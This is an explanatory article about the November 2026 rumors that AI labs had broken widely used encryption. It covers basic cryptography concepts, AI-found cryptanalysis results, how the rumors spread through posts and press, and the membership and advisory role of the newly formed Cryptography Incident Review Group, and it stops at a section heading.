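# The Cryptography Incident Review Group and the AI encryption rumors of November 2026

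## What it means to break encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break encryption. Until recently a small community of human specialists did this work, but in 2026 AI models began to produce new cryptanalysis too. By late November rumors were spreading that AI companies had found ways to break widely used encryption, and twenty-one cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to advise on how to disclose and respond to such breaks. Its first case came on November 30, when the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. On December 5 Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI acknowledged that they had reported separate, unpublished weaknesses to the US government.

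How much a reported "break" matters to someone with a bank account depends on which part of the encryption it concerns and what kind of break it is. Cryptographers use the word far more broadly than most people do.

### Symmetric and public-key cryptography

In symmetric cryptography, both sides use the same secret key to lock and unlock messages. The usual choice is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. AES is fast, but two parties who have never met need a way to share a key without eavesdroppers learning it. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving a party two matching keys, one to publish and one to keep private. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), almost all encryption was symmetric until 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced the public-key system RSA.

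A customer who opens a bank's website uses both kinds within a fraction of a second. The browser and the bank's server follow TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. In outline:

1. The browser makes a fresh pair of keys and sends the public one to the server. The server makes its own pair and sends its public key back.
2. The server also sends a certificate, which ties the bank's name to a long-term public key, and signs the exchange with the matching private key. The browser checks the signature, which only the holder of that private key could have made.
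3. Each side combines its own private key from step 1 with the other side's public key. The arithmetic gives both the same secret number. An eavesdropper who saw only the public keys cannot work it out.
4. Both sides turn that number into a symmetric key, and a cipher such as AES encrypts everything that follows, including the password and the payments.

Kostyuk and Landau (2022) list the algorithms in version 1.3 of TLS, including Diffie-Hellman (the key exchange just described) and AES with 128- or 256-bit keys.

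The damage from a break depends on which part of the system is broken. Someone who breaks the key exchange can read the session and any earlier sessions they recorded that used the same method. Someone who learns to forge signatures can pose as a bank or send out fake software updates, but only from then on. A break of AES would expose encrypted disks and stored files as well as web traffic.

### The problems that keep keys secret

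Every public-key system needs a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. RSA uses multiplication. It is easy to multiply 101 by 113 and get 11,413, but finding the two primes from 11,413 takes some trial and error. For the 600-digit numbers in real RSA keys, nobody has published a method that would find the primes in any useful time on ordinary computers. Elliptic-curve systems use points on a curve and a rule for adding them. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point. Finding k from that sum is the discrete logarithm problem.

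A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical hard task is to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. The task can also be expressed with linear equations. School algebra can solve a few hundred equations in a few hundred unknowns if the equations are exact. If each one contains a small random error, this method fails because combining the equations also combines the errors until they are too large to recover the answer. Cryptographers call this problem Learning with Errors, and in systems that use it, the solution is the private key.

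In an unstructured lattice, the coefficients of the equations are independent random numbers, so a block of 256 rows and 256 columns takes 65,536 of them. In a structured lattice, a simple rule generates all the other rows from the first, so the same block takes only 256 numbers. This saves space and computing time but gives an attacker a pattern to work with. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that systems using unstructured lattices are less efficient but "may offer fewer avenues for attack".

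Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers believe they are hard because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, repeats a remark by Ian Cassels that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle", and that the mathematics is what an attacker can use. AES is mostly muddle, with many rounds of scrambling and little pattern to exploit. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices are much more mathematical, and Cook sees no reason why lattices should be immune to new discoveries. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers adds that mathematicians easily find functions that seem hard to reverse, whereas only a few highly structured operations let strangers agree on a secret. These arguments are about likelihood, so AES could still have a flaw that nobody has noticed, though few cryptographers expect one.

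### Security in bits

Cryptographers measure the strength of encryption in bits. A system has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. For a good symmetric cipher, the best known attack is hardly better than trying every key, so its security level roughly matches its key length.

An attacker who can try a billion billion (10¹⁸) keys a second could try every possible 64-bit key in about 18 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key at the same rate would take about ten trillion years, some 800 times the age of the universe, because each extra bit doubles the work. Public-key systems need longer keys for the same strength because factoring and related problems can be solved faster than by trying every key. An RSA key of 2,048 bits gives only about 112 bits of security.

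To cryptographers, a break is any attack that takes less work than the designers claimed it would. If the designers of a cipher claim 128 bits of security and a researcher publishes an attack that takes 2¹²⁰ steps, the cipher counts as broken, because the attack takes 1/256 of the claimed work. The attacker above would still need about 42 billion years to carry it out. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, calls this bar "infamously low". A practical break, one that somebody has the resources to carry out, is much rarer.

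### Software bugs and mathematical weaknesses

The headline "AI has broken encryption" could describe a programming error, such as code that leaks the key through small differences in timing or an application that calls the encryption library incorrectly. The algorithm is still sound, and a software update fixes the problem. The headline could also describe a flaw in the algorithm's mathematics. Every correct implementation then has the flaw, no patch removes it, and users need larger parameters or a different algorithm.

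*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes cases from that year of both coding errors and design flaws. In April, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found coding errors that created vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two libraries of encryption software. In July, Anthropic announced that the model had found a weakness in the design of HAWK, a digital signature scheme still under evaluation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes encryption standards. The weakness affected no deployed system. Mathematical flaws also vary in severity. HAWK lost part of its claimed security margin, which larger keys could restore. In 2022, researchers published an attack that completely broke SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour on a standard PC.

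How long people stay exposed depends heavily on the type of flaw. A vendor can often ship a patch within days, but new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to be integrated into products, a figure AI Frontiers attributes to NIST.

### Classical and quantum attacks

A classical attack runs on ordinary computers, while a quantum attack needs a quantum computer, which stores information in quantum states and can do certain calculations far faster. In 1994 Peter Shor found efficient ways for a quantum computer to factor large numbers and solve the discrete logarithm problem. A large enough quantum computer would therefore break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

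Nobody is known to have a quantum computer that can break public-key encryption. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum to US federal agencies, says steady progress may produce one in the coming decade. Andrew Regenscheid, a NIST mathematician interviewed for NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, says present machines are much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography, and gives no date for when that might change. AES is less vulnerable to quantum attack than the public-key systems. The best general quantum method for searching through keys still takes about 2¹²⁸ steps against a 256-bit key.

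An efficient classical attack on elliptic curves would thus be an emergency as soon as someone found it, while a quantum attack has to wait for the hardware. That wait protects less than it seems to, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, a risk that President Trump cited in an executive order of June 22, 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026). A medical record sent over the internet this year may still be sensitive in twenty years. A classical attack on the key exchange would expose the recorded traffic immediately, so an unpublished attack of that sort would be very valuable to anyone who had been recording.

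### Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of public-key systems that run on ordinary phones and laptops and are meant to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. They have to be in place long before a large quantum computer exists, because replacing current systems is slow and because encrypted messages recorded now could be decrypted later.

NIST opened a public competition in 2016 and received 82 candidate algorithms. Researchers around the world spent years attacking them, and NIST chose four in 2022. Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post-quantum encryption standards* gives their original names and uses. Kyber (now ML-KEM) protects key exchange, while Dilithium (now ML-DSA), FALCON and SPHINCS+ produce digital signatures. In August 2024, NIST published finished standards for all but FALCON.

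ML-KEM does the job of steps 1 and 3 in the bank connection. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) describes the procedure using two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice makes a pair of keys and sends Bob the public one. Bob uses it to produce a secret key and a scrambled version of that key, and sends her the scrambled version. Alice recovers the secret key with her private key, and the two can then switch to symmetric encryption. To learn the secret key, an eavesdropper would have to solve a structured form of Learning with Errors. ML-KEM comes in three sizes, ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, and the larger ones are stronger but slower.

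ML-DSA and FALCON use structured lattices too. SPHINCS+ is the only one of NIST's first four choices that doesn't use lattices, and its signatures are larger and slower to make. A discovery about structured lattices could therefore affect most of the new standards at once.

Martin says ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. It usually runs there in a hybrid with an older algorithm, which an attacker would also have to break. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the programs that use or support ML-KEM. ML-DSA has spread more slowly. Ryan says this is because key exchange was more urgent, since a future quantum computer could decrypt today's traffic.

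### Asymptotic and practical results

Theorists often describe an attack by how the computation it requires grows with the size of the problem. Such a result, called asymptotic, can be correct and important without affecting any system in use.

Suppose the best known attack on a system of size n, method A, takes 2ⁿ steps. A researcher then discovers method B, which takes 2⁵⁰⁰ × n³ steps. Each time n increases by one, the number of steps for A doubles. The number for B grows much more slowly, because 2⁵⁰⁰ is constant and n³ grows slowly. A theorist would call B a dramatic improvement, because the system no longer becomes exponentially harder to attack as n increases.

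| Size n | Steps for method A | Steps for method B |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁵²¹ |
| 528 | 2⁵²⁸ | about 2⁵²⁷ |
| 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 2⁵³⁰ |

B takes fewer steps than the known attack only from about n = 528. If everyone uses the system at n = 128, B is useless, because it takes vastly more steps than the known attack, which was already infeasible. Even at n = 1,000, where B takes far fewer steps than the known attack, nobody could carry out the 2⁵³⁰ steps it needs. Computer scientists call such methods "galactic", and CIRG applied the word to the quantum attack on structured lattices in Anthropic's papers.

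Method B still deserves attention, because the first version of a new method is often inefficient and later researchers may improve it. If someone reduced the factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰, method B would take 2⁸¹ steps at n = 128, and the attacker with 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in about four weeks. Whether anyone can make such a reduction is a separate research question, and the original result may not help answer it.

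### NIST, the NSA and CISA

Three US agencies do most of the public work on these standards. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes the standards, which federal agencies must use. NIST's *Post-quantum cryptography* page describes wide adoption by other governments and industry. In the ML-KEM standard, NIST commits to formally reviewing the standard every five years and to reevaluating it if NIST learns of a mathematical weakness in the algorithm.

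NIST's standards do not bind national security systems, such as those that carry classified information. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which algorithms those systems may use. Its approved list, given in slides by Stern (2026), includes AES-256 and, from the lattice standards, only the largest sizes, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reported on December 2 that the agency had urged operators of these systems to speed up their move to PQC ahead of a January 1 deadline. The NSA also intercepts and decrypts foreign communications, so it can have reasons both to repair a newly found weakness and to keep quiet about it.

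The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure put the standards into use, but does not write them. In January 2026, for example, CISA (2026) released a list of the kinds of hardware and software that use PQC standards.

Under the June executive order, civilian agencies must move their most important systems to PQC for key exchange by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order, as published in the Federal Register, deals mainly with this migration and covers little about newly discovered breaks. It calls for a draft rule under which federal contractors would accept reports of cryptographic vulnerabilities, but its examples are a lack of encryption and the use of unapproved algorithms. The order contains no procedure for a company that finds a flaw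 in an approved algorithm.

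## How the rumors grew

Many specialists took the rumors of November 2026 seriously, with some reason, even though there was almost no public evidence for them. In July an AI model had found a weakness in a candidate for a US signature standard, and during the autumn AI systems proved a series of famous conjectures.

### The July results on HAWK and AES

On July 28, Anthropic announced the weakness in HAWK together with a faster attack on a cut-down version of AES. Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, had found both.

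The HAWK attack was the more serious of the two. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said it roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. HAWK's designers had published a deliberately weak version as a challenge, and Anthropic's code defeats that version in a few hours. The attack still takes exponential time against the sizes meant for real use. Larger keys would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Green thought it very unlikely that the scheme would now become a standard. In Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*, Thomas Espitau, who has published research on HAWK, calls the attack perhaps the most significant cryptanalytic result of the year. He adds that candidates exist so that people can attack them before anyone deploys them.

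The AES result matters less, although it sounds more alarming. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often test new attacks on versions with fewer. Anthropic's researchers reported an attack on seven rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it does not work on all ten. Even against seven rounds, by Green's figures, an attacker needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of text that the attacker has chosen. At a billion billion pieces per second, that encryption would take about 1.3 million years.

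According to Green, Anthropic's team did little to steer the model. They told it to find new attacks and kept it working until it found some. He mentioned in passing a budget of around $100,000, which any government could afford. He concluded that models could now understand published attacks, combine them into new ones and extend them without detailed human help.

He also pointed out that the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, told Live Science much the same. She estimated that only a few dozen people in the world seriously scrutinize any one post-quantum candidate, so a model that finds what they missed in two years has mostly shown how little review the candidate received. If she is right, the HAWK result is weak evidence about the security of RSA, which researchers have been attacking since 1977. Green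 was less comfortable about the older systems, because he thought too few people have worked even on RSA for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

Green also warned about the difficulty of checking results, since models produce many that look right but are wrong. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code, but nobody can run the AES attack, which takes 2⁸⁹ operations, so experts have to check it on paper. An unpublished result that reaches the public as a rumor has not had even a check on paper.

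### The autumn's proofs

On October 6, OpenAI published results that included faster methods for multiplying matrices and computing Fourier transforms, both very common in computing. In November, Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed. On November 23, both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which says roughly that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, takes an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute once the table is large. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had treated this conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the central open question of their field.

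None of these theorems threatens encryption. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a web page that tracks the evidence for claims that RSA has fallen, notes that nobody has used the new proofs about primes to factor numbers faster. The proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that certain polynomials are hard to compute, which is mildly encouraging for cryptographers, who rely on hard problems. The proofs fed the rumors because they showed how capable the models had become.

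On November 28, Cook noted that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the areas of mathematics in which AI-assisted proofs had appeared. He took this as one bit of evidence that the labs were holding something back, but he also gave a reason to doubt it. Proving a conjecture that nearly everyone already believes, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would not break any encryption. An attack needs a new idea, and Cook thought finding one takes more creativity than settling a conjecture.

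The autumn's results weaken this argument somewhat, because several were new algorithms and some contradicted what experts expected. America 2.0 lists two disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows roughly as n², but OpenAI proved on November 24 that the exponent is 9/4. Still, the new methods for logic puzzles are only slightly faster than the assumption allowed, and they have no known connection with factoring.

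### Aaronson's posts of November 25 and 27

Aaronson spends most of that post, published on November 25, celebrating the new theorems. Toward the end he turns to cryptography and makes two statements that were easy to confuse. He predicts, without giving a date, that AI will also discover surprising algorithms, and that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". He then says he is "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the AI labs are already "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area".

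This second statement is about the present, but Aaronson had not seen the work himself. He wrote that he was much less confident about what the bombshells were, and worried that the details had been mangled in "a game of Telephone". He told readers anxious about their Bitcoin to look elsewhere, because he did not know whether its signatures were safe.

According to America 2.0, rumors of this kind had been spreading on X since October without a named source. Now a respected theorist had posted one under his own name, though he could vouch only that people he trusted had told him something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk was, in hindsight, a misreading of this post.

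Two days later, Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, distinguished more clearly between what he knew and what he had only heard rumored. In the post, he imagines a financial newsletter phoning during his Thanksgiving dinner to ask whether the labs have broken RSA. He answers that he has "specific information" about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, and that it "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He has also heard endless rumors about what else the labs might have, including breaks that would be dangerous if they were real, but he has no specific information about those.

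Aaronson gave two reasons for taking the dangerous rumors seriously anyway. Many earlier rumors about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had proved true, and it would be astonishing luck if every current system survived "the newly superhuman AI mathematicians" unscathed. These are reasons to expect a break eventually, but they are not evidence that a lab already had one. Anthropic and OpenAI did turn out to have other, unpublished findings, but in November Aaronson could not tell which rumors, if any, were true.

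The Financial Times called one of Aaronson's posts "very annoying", and others on social media accused him of spreading rumors for attention. In *Cryptopocalypse*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) described the talk about AI companies cracking encryption as irresponsible rumor-mongering. Aaronson (2026) replied in *Now It Can Be Told* that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him directly. His posts contained the necessary caveats, but they also used the word "bombshells", which headlines then repeated.

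### The reports in Nature and the Guardian

On November 26, Nature published a story by Davide Castelvecchi and asked in the headline whether AI had just cracked internet encryption. Castelvecchi wrote that he could not confirm the rumors. He explained that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problems behind public-key cryptography would change the field, because the work needed for an attack would grow relatively slowly as keys got longer. He cautioned that such an algorithm can still be too slow to use.

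Some of this care was lost in the retelling. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Castelvecchi but describes polynomial time as a benchmark for problems that are "feasibly breakable". It does add that experts disagree about what such an algorithm could do in practice. It also repeats advice that Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had given Nature. Yu said that a company with a practical attack should announce that the attack exists, withhold the details and give the world time to move to safer systems, but he did not say that any company had one.

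The Guardian followed on November 28 with a headline about "bombshell" revelations that could cause global chaos. The story reported that "no concrete announcements have come from AI companies" about encryption, so America 2.0 attached a caution to its link. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that Aaronson told the Guardian of solid rumors that powerful models had made progress on decades-old mathematical problems connected with encryption. The Guardian added that hackers might soon find it easier to read bank transactions, diplomatic cables and private emails.

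The Guardian's report of a break came from Aaronson, so a reader who had also seen his first post might have counted one source as two. In both cases, he was describing what other people had told him. The day before the Guardian story appeared, he had written that the only result he had specific information about did not endanger any system in use.

### The claim about RSA-2048

By that weekend, a much more specific claim was spreading, that a leading AI lab had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Neither of Aaronson's posts supports it. The first doesn't mention RSA, and the second mentions it in a question from the imaginary caller. Claims about RSA had circulated since October, some alongside claims that someone had proved P = NP. America 2.0 found no named source for the RSA claims.

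One real event may have made the claim sound plausible. TGRT Haber's *RSA 2048 nedir, kırıldı mı?* (2026), a Turkish explainer, reports that the factoring of RSA-896 in September had revived discussion of AI's role in cryptography. RSA-896 is an 896-bit number from a public list of factoring challenges. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published method.

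A practical break of RSA-2048 would also be unusually easy to prove. A lab could publish the two prime factors of an unsolved challenge number, and anyone could check them by multiplying, without learning how the lab had found them. No lab did this. That proves little, since a company that wanted to keep an attack secret would have published nothing, but it meant the claim had no support except that people kept repeating it.

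"RSA-2048 is broken" could also have meant that some implementations of RSA were flawed, rather than RSA itself. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in how certain Infineon security chips generated keys, which made even 2,048-bit keys from those chips practical to factor. America 2.0 notes that an AI system could break many real keys by finding more flaws like this, even if the underlying mathematics stayed sound.

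The claim reached its largest audience through Elon Musk. Over the weekend he replied to a post on X suggesting that a frontier lab might have found a way to crack RSA-2048. He wrote that he had "heard this from a few people", according to the Reuters report *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (The Straits Times, 2026). He named nobody and gave no details. Musk develops AI models and may well hear news from other labs, but these people could have been repeating the same posts everyone else had read.

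Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, had already tried to calm its customers. Anyone who could forge the digital signatures on a blockchain could spend other people's coins. In a blog post on November 28, the company said there was no credible evidence that advances in AI directly threatened its customers' assets, according to *AI“攻破”加密货币安全？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report by 智通财经. Coinbase also said that nobody had demonstrated a practical break of a blockchain signature, according to a news flash from 新浪财经 (2026), the finance desk of the Chinese portal Sina. Most blockchains use elliptic curves for their signatures, so Coinbase was addressing a broader worry than the one about RSA. The company had a commercial interest in reassuring people. Its statement described the public record accurately, but could not rule out something that a lab had kept secret.

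On November 30 the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told Reuters that its cryptography experts were "reviewing the matter intensively" and declined to say more until they had finished. According to the same report in The Straits Times, no AI lab had publicly claimed such a break and cybersecurity experts were skeptical.

A national security agency can be expected to look into a rumor this large, and the BSI did not say it had any evidence of its own. Futurism nevertheless ran Tangermann's article under a headline saying that the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked". The BSI's statement to Reuters contained no such warning. In *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, Paganini (2026) reported more accurately the same day that no public evidence showed a break. The claim was now associated with a famous businessman and a government agency, though neither had added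 any facts about RSA.

### The hash of a title

Some of the few people with first-hand knowledge left hints. Over the weekend, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, shared a link to a statement that "has not been published yet", on the website of the newly launched CIRG. According to 科技日报, the AI commentator Andrew Curran noticed that the online agenda for a closed meeting of cryptographers at MIT on November 17 had listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, and that someone had later changed the session's title to "discussion". Curran guessed that Anthropic had made a major theoretical advance. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and a member of CIRG, did not deny that the labs had found something, but said that some of the speculation was exaggerated and some was wrong.

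The most revealing hint came from Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain, who said Anthropic's paper had been part of a briefing he received. On Sunday, November 29, he posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Hoskinson could therefore reveal the title later and prove he had known it on Sunday.

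This precaution fails if the text is easy to guess, because anyone can hash one candidate after another until the strings match. The usual remedy is to add random characters, called a salt, before hashing, but Hoskinson had not done so. Michael DeBono used the AI models Gemini and Fable to try plausible titles, and by 7:10 on Monday morning, according to Mowshowitz's timeline, he had found the right one. He had guessed the input without breaking the hash function.

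The title described quantum algorithms for certain kinds of lattices. A paper on that subject concerned the newer post-quantum systems, and its main attack would need a quantum computer. The title fitted Aaronson's description of a theoretical breakthrough with no immediate danger, and nothing in it supported the rumor about RSA-2048.

Aaronson wrote later that day that he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumors began, since the result posed no imminent threat. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and to the US government, and their reviews may explain some of the delay. But the company said nothing over the weekend to correct the wilder claims, while one of its engineers directed people to an empty page. It could have answered part of the speculation by stating briefly that the coming papers did not affect RSA, without revealing the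 mathematics.

On the morning of November 30, Anthropic still had not announced anything. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the company was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, but did not say whether the discovery posed an immediate threat. The BSI had not finished its review. Aaronson, posting shortly after noon in Texas, said that for the more dangerous breaks he still had only rumors "whose chain of custody I can't trace". Nobody had publicly shown a practical break of RSA or any other widely used system.

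## Who formed the group and what it offers

The empty page that Weis had shared belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which went public over the weekend of November 28 and 29. Outsiders could see only its one short website. There, CIRG describes its members as cryptographers "aiming to review and help navigate cryptanalytic advances", offers three kinds of advice, lists 21 names and gives an email address for potential contributors. It names no founder or chair. The site did not mention AI or identify any broken algorithm, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*.

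### The 21 members

CIRG gives each member's name and affiliation but no specialty. Sorted roughly by their main research, the members are:

| Field | Member | Affiliation | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattices | Divesh Aggarwal | National University of Singapore | Algorithms for lattice problems and their limits |
| | Vadim Lyubashevsky | IBM Research | Lattice encryption and signatures |
| | Daniele Micciancio | UC San Diego | How hard lattice problems are |
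| | Phong Nguyen | Inria Paris and ENS/PSL | Attacks on lattice systems |
| | Chris Peikert | University of Michigan | Theory behind Learning with Errors |
| | Noah Stephens-Davidowitz | Cornell University | Algorithms for lattice problems and their limits |
| | Vinod Vaikuntanathan | MIT, RESI and Duality Technologies | Computing on encrypted data |
| Proof systems | Alessandro Chiesa | EPFL | Short proofs that a computation is correct |
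| | Giacomo Fenzi | EPFL | Proof systems built from hash functions |
| | Yael Tauman Kalai | MIT | Checking work done by untrusted computers |
| | Jonathan Rouach | QEDIT and ZKProof.org | Products and standards for zero-knowledge proofs |
| | Justin Thaler | Georgetown University and a16z | Fast proof systems |
| Attacks | Matthew Green | Johns Hopkins University | Flaws in deployed protocols, privacy |
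| | Nadia Heninger | UC San Diego and Inria Saclay | Weak keys on the internet |
| | Alexander May | Ruhr University Bochum | Mathematical attacks on RSA and post-quantum systems |
| | Eran Tromer | Boston University | Keys leaked by hardware and software |
| Complexity theory and foundations | Ryan Williams | MIT | Limits on what computers can do efficiently |
| | Dan Boneh | Stanford University | Public-key cryptography |
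| | Aayush Jain | Carnegie Mellon University | Program obfuscation |
| | Huijia (Rachel) Lin | University of Washington | Program obfuscation, secure computation |
| | Stefano Tessaro | University of Washington | Mathematical proofs of security |

Lattices are by far the best covered subject. Lyubashevsky helped design ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In 2010 he, Peikert and Oded Regev introduced Ring-LWE, an early structured form of Learning with Errors. Nguyen has often worked on attacks. In 2006 he and Regev showed how to recover the secret key of NTRUSign, an early lattice signature scheme, from a few hundred of its signatures. People could guess at the subject of the first case because the roster included so many lattice specialists, and the security writer Bruce Schneier drew his own inference from it.

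Proof systems let one computer prove to another that a calculation is correct without the second repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof does this while revealing nothing else. Many blockchains use such proofs, which explains why the list includes Rouach, whose company QEDIT develops them, and Thaler, who also works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency and AI. In principle, a researcher disclosing an attack could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it works without revealing how, though CIRG has not said it plans to ask for one.

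The members who specialize in attacks know best how cryptography fails in practice. In 2012 Heninger and three colleagues scanned the internet and found that they could compute the private keys of about 0.5% of TLS servers, because those machines had generated their keys with too little randomness. Green reviewed Anthropic's July results in a blog post, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), where he describes his own work as designing and analyzing systems for wireless networks, payments and digital content protection.

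Williams is the only member who is mainly a complexity theorist. Complexity theorists study how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and some of the assumptions that AI systems refuted in the autumn came from their field. Jain and Lin work on program obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still runs but nobody can learn its secrets from the code.

The largest gap is symmetric cryptography. Nobody on the list works mainly on designing or attacking ciphers such as AES. Tessaro has proved results about systems built from symmetric ciphers, but such proofs usually assume that the cipher is sound. In 2005 Tromer and two colleagues showed how one program could steal another's AES keys by timing access to memory, but that attack exploits the way AES is implemented rather than the cipher itself. If a company claimed a better attack on AES, as Anthropic did in July for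 the seven-round version, CIRG would probably need outside specialists to check it.

The group also has no member who works mainly on quantum algorithms, although several have worked with them. Nobody in it comes from a browser maker, certificate authority, standards agency or bank. Fourteen members hold posts at US universities, and none is affiliated with an institution in China, where researchers also look for attacks on lattice-based cryptography and would have to respond to any break.

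All 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and CIRG lists their affiliations "for identification only". MIT and IBM have therefore not endorsed anything the group publishes. The members also cannot commit their employers' money, staff or products to a response.

### Advice on disclosure, communication and resilience

CIRG's one-sentence description of its services lists advice on disclosing a break, communicating with those affected and planning for "cryptographic resilience", the ability to keep systems secure when one algorithm fails. It gives no examples, so the following case is invented.

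Suppose a researcher finds a way to forge signatures in a widely used scheme in 2⁸⁰ steps. An attacker who can do 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about two weeks for each forgery, so a rich government could carry out the attack but an ordinary criminal could not. A software company signs its updates with this scheme, and a bank runs the company's software.

The researcher has to decide whom to tell about the attack first, how long to wait before publishing, and whether to warn the public that the attack exists while keeping the method secret. CIRG could suggest specialists to check the work and help design a demonstration, such as forging a signature in a deliberately weakened version of the scheme, since the researcher probably lacks the resources to attack the real one. The software company would want to hear early enough to prepare a new release. The bank would want to hear early too, but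 each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and the bank can't do much until the company has a fix.

**Communication.** The researcher understands the mathematics but may not know who uses the scheme. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) notes this gap. A cryptographer can show that a mathematical property fails, but a software maintainer has to find out whether a product relies on that property in a version people still use. In this case the software company would need the exact key sizes and uses at risk. The bank would need a much plainer notice, saying that someone might send it a forged update, that the attack does not expose recorded transactions, and which updates it can trust in the meantime.

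Much of the work on resilience has to happen before anyone finds a break. The researcher could explain which alternative schemes share the weakness, so that nobody replaces one vulnerable algorithm with another. The software company could sign every update with a hybrid of two schemes based on different mathematics. The bank could keep an inventory of the algorithms it uses and write into its contracts how quickly suppliers must replace a broken one. Without an inventory, it could spend the first weeks of an emergency finding out which systems use the broken algorithm.

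CIRG could only advise. GeekRadar contrasts this role with that of NIST, which can set conditions for products sold to the US government, and that of software publishers, who can tell customers which release contains a fix. CircleID notes that a practical break of a widely used algorithm could also require coordination with certificate authorities and network operators. CIRG might help these organizations reach the same understanding of a problem, but each would still decide what to do.

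### What the group has not said

The day after the Guardian's story, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG's website did not explain how the group chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. The word "advise" suggests that it has none. The group has also not said whether it needs money or who provides it.

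If CIRG reviews only what companies bring to it, companies will choose the subjects it publishes on. During the last weekend of November, the public was most worried by a claim that someone had broken RSA-2048. CIRG's first statement was about Anthropic's lattice results and did not address that claim. The group may have had no evidence to review, but it has not said whether it would ever investigate a rumor on its own initiative.

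The group has published no rules on conflicts of interest and has not explained how its 21 members agree on a text. Its first statement is signed only in the group's name, so readers cannot tell whether every member studied the results or whether anyone disagreed.

The group's arrangements for receiving secrets are just as unclear. The site lists an ordinary email address but no public key for encrypting messages. It invites people to "contribute", which could mean joining the work or reporting an attack. A researcher with a practical break would want to know how many members will read the message, whether any of them would pass it to an employer or a government, and how long the group would keep it confidential. A volunteer group in its first week could reasonably have left these basic questions unsettled, but someone with a dangerous result would be wise to ask them before sending any details.

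### The launch and the empty page
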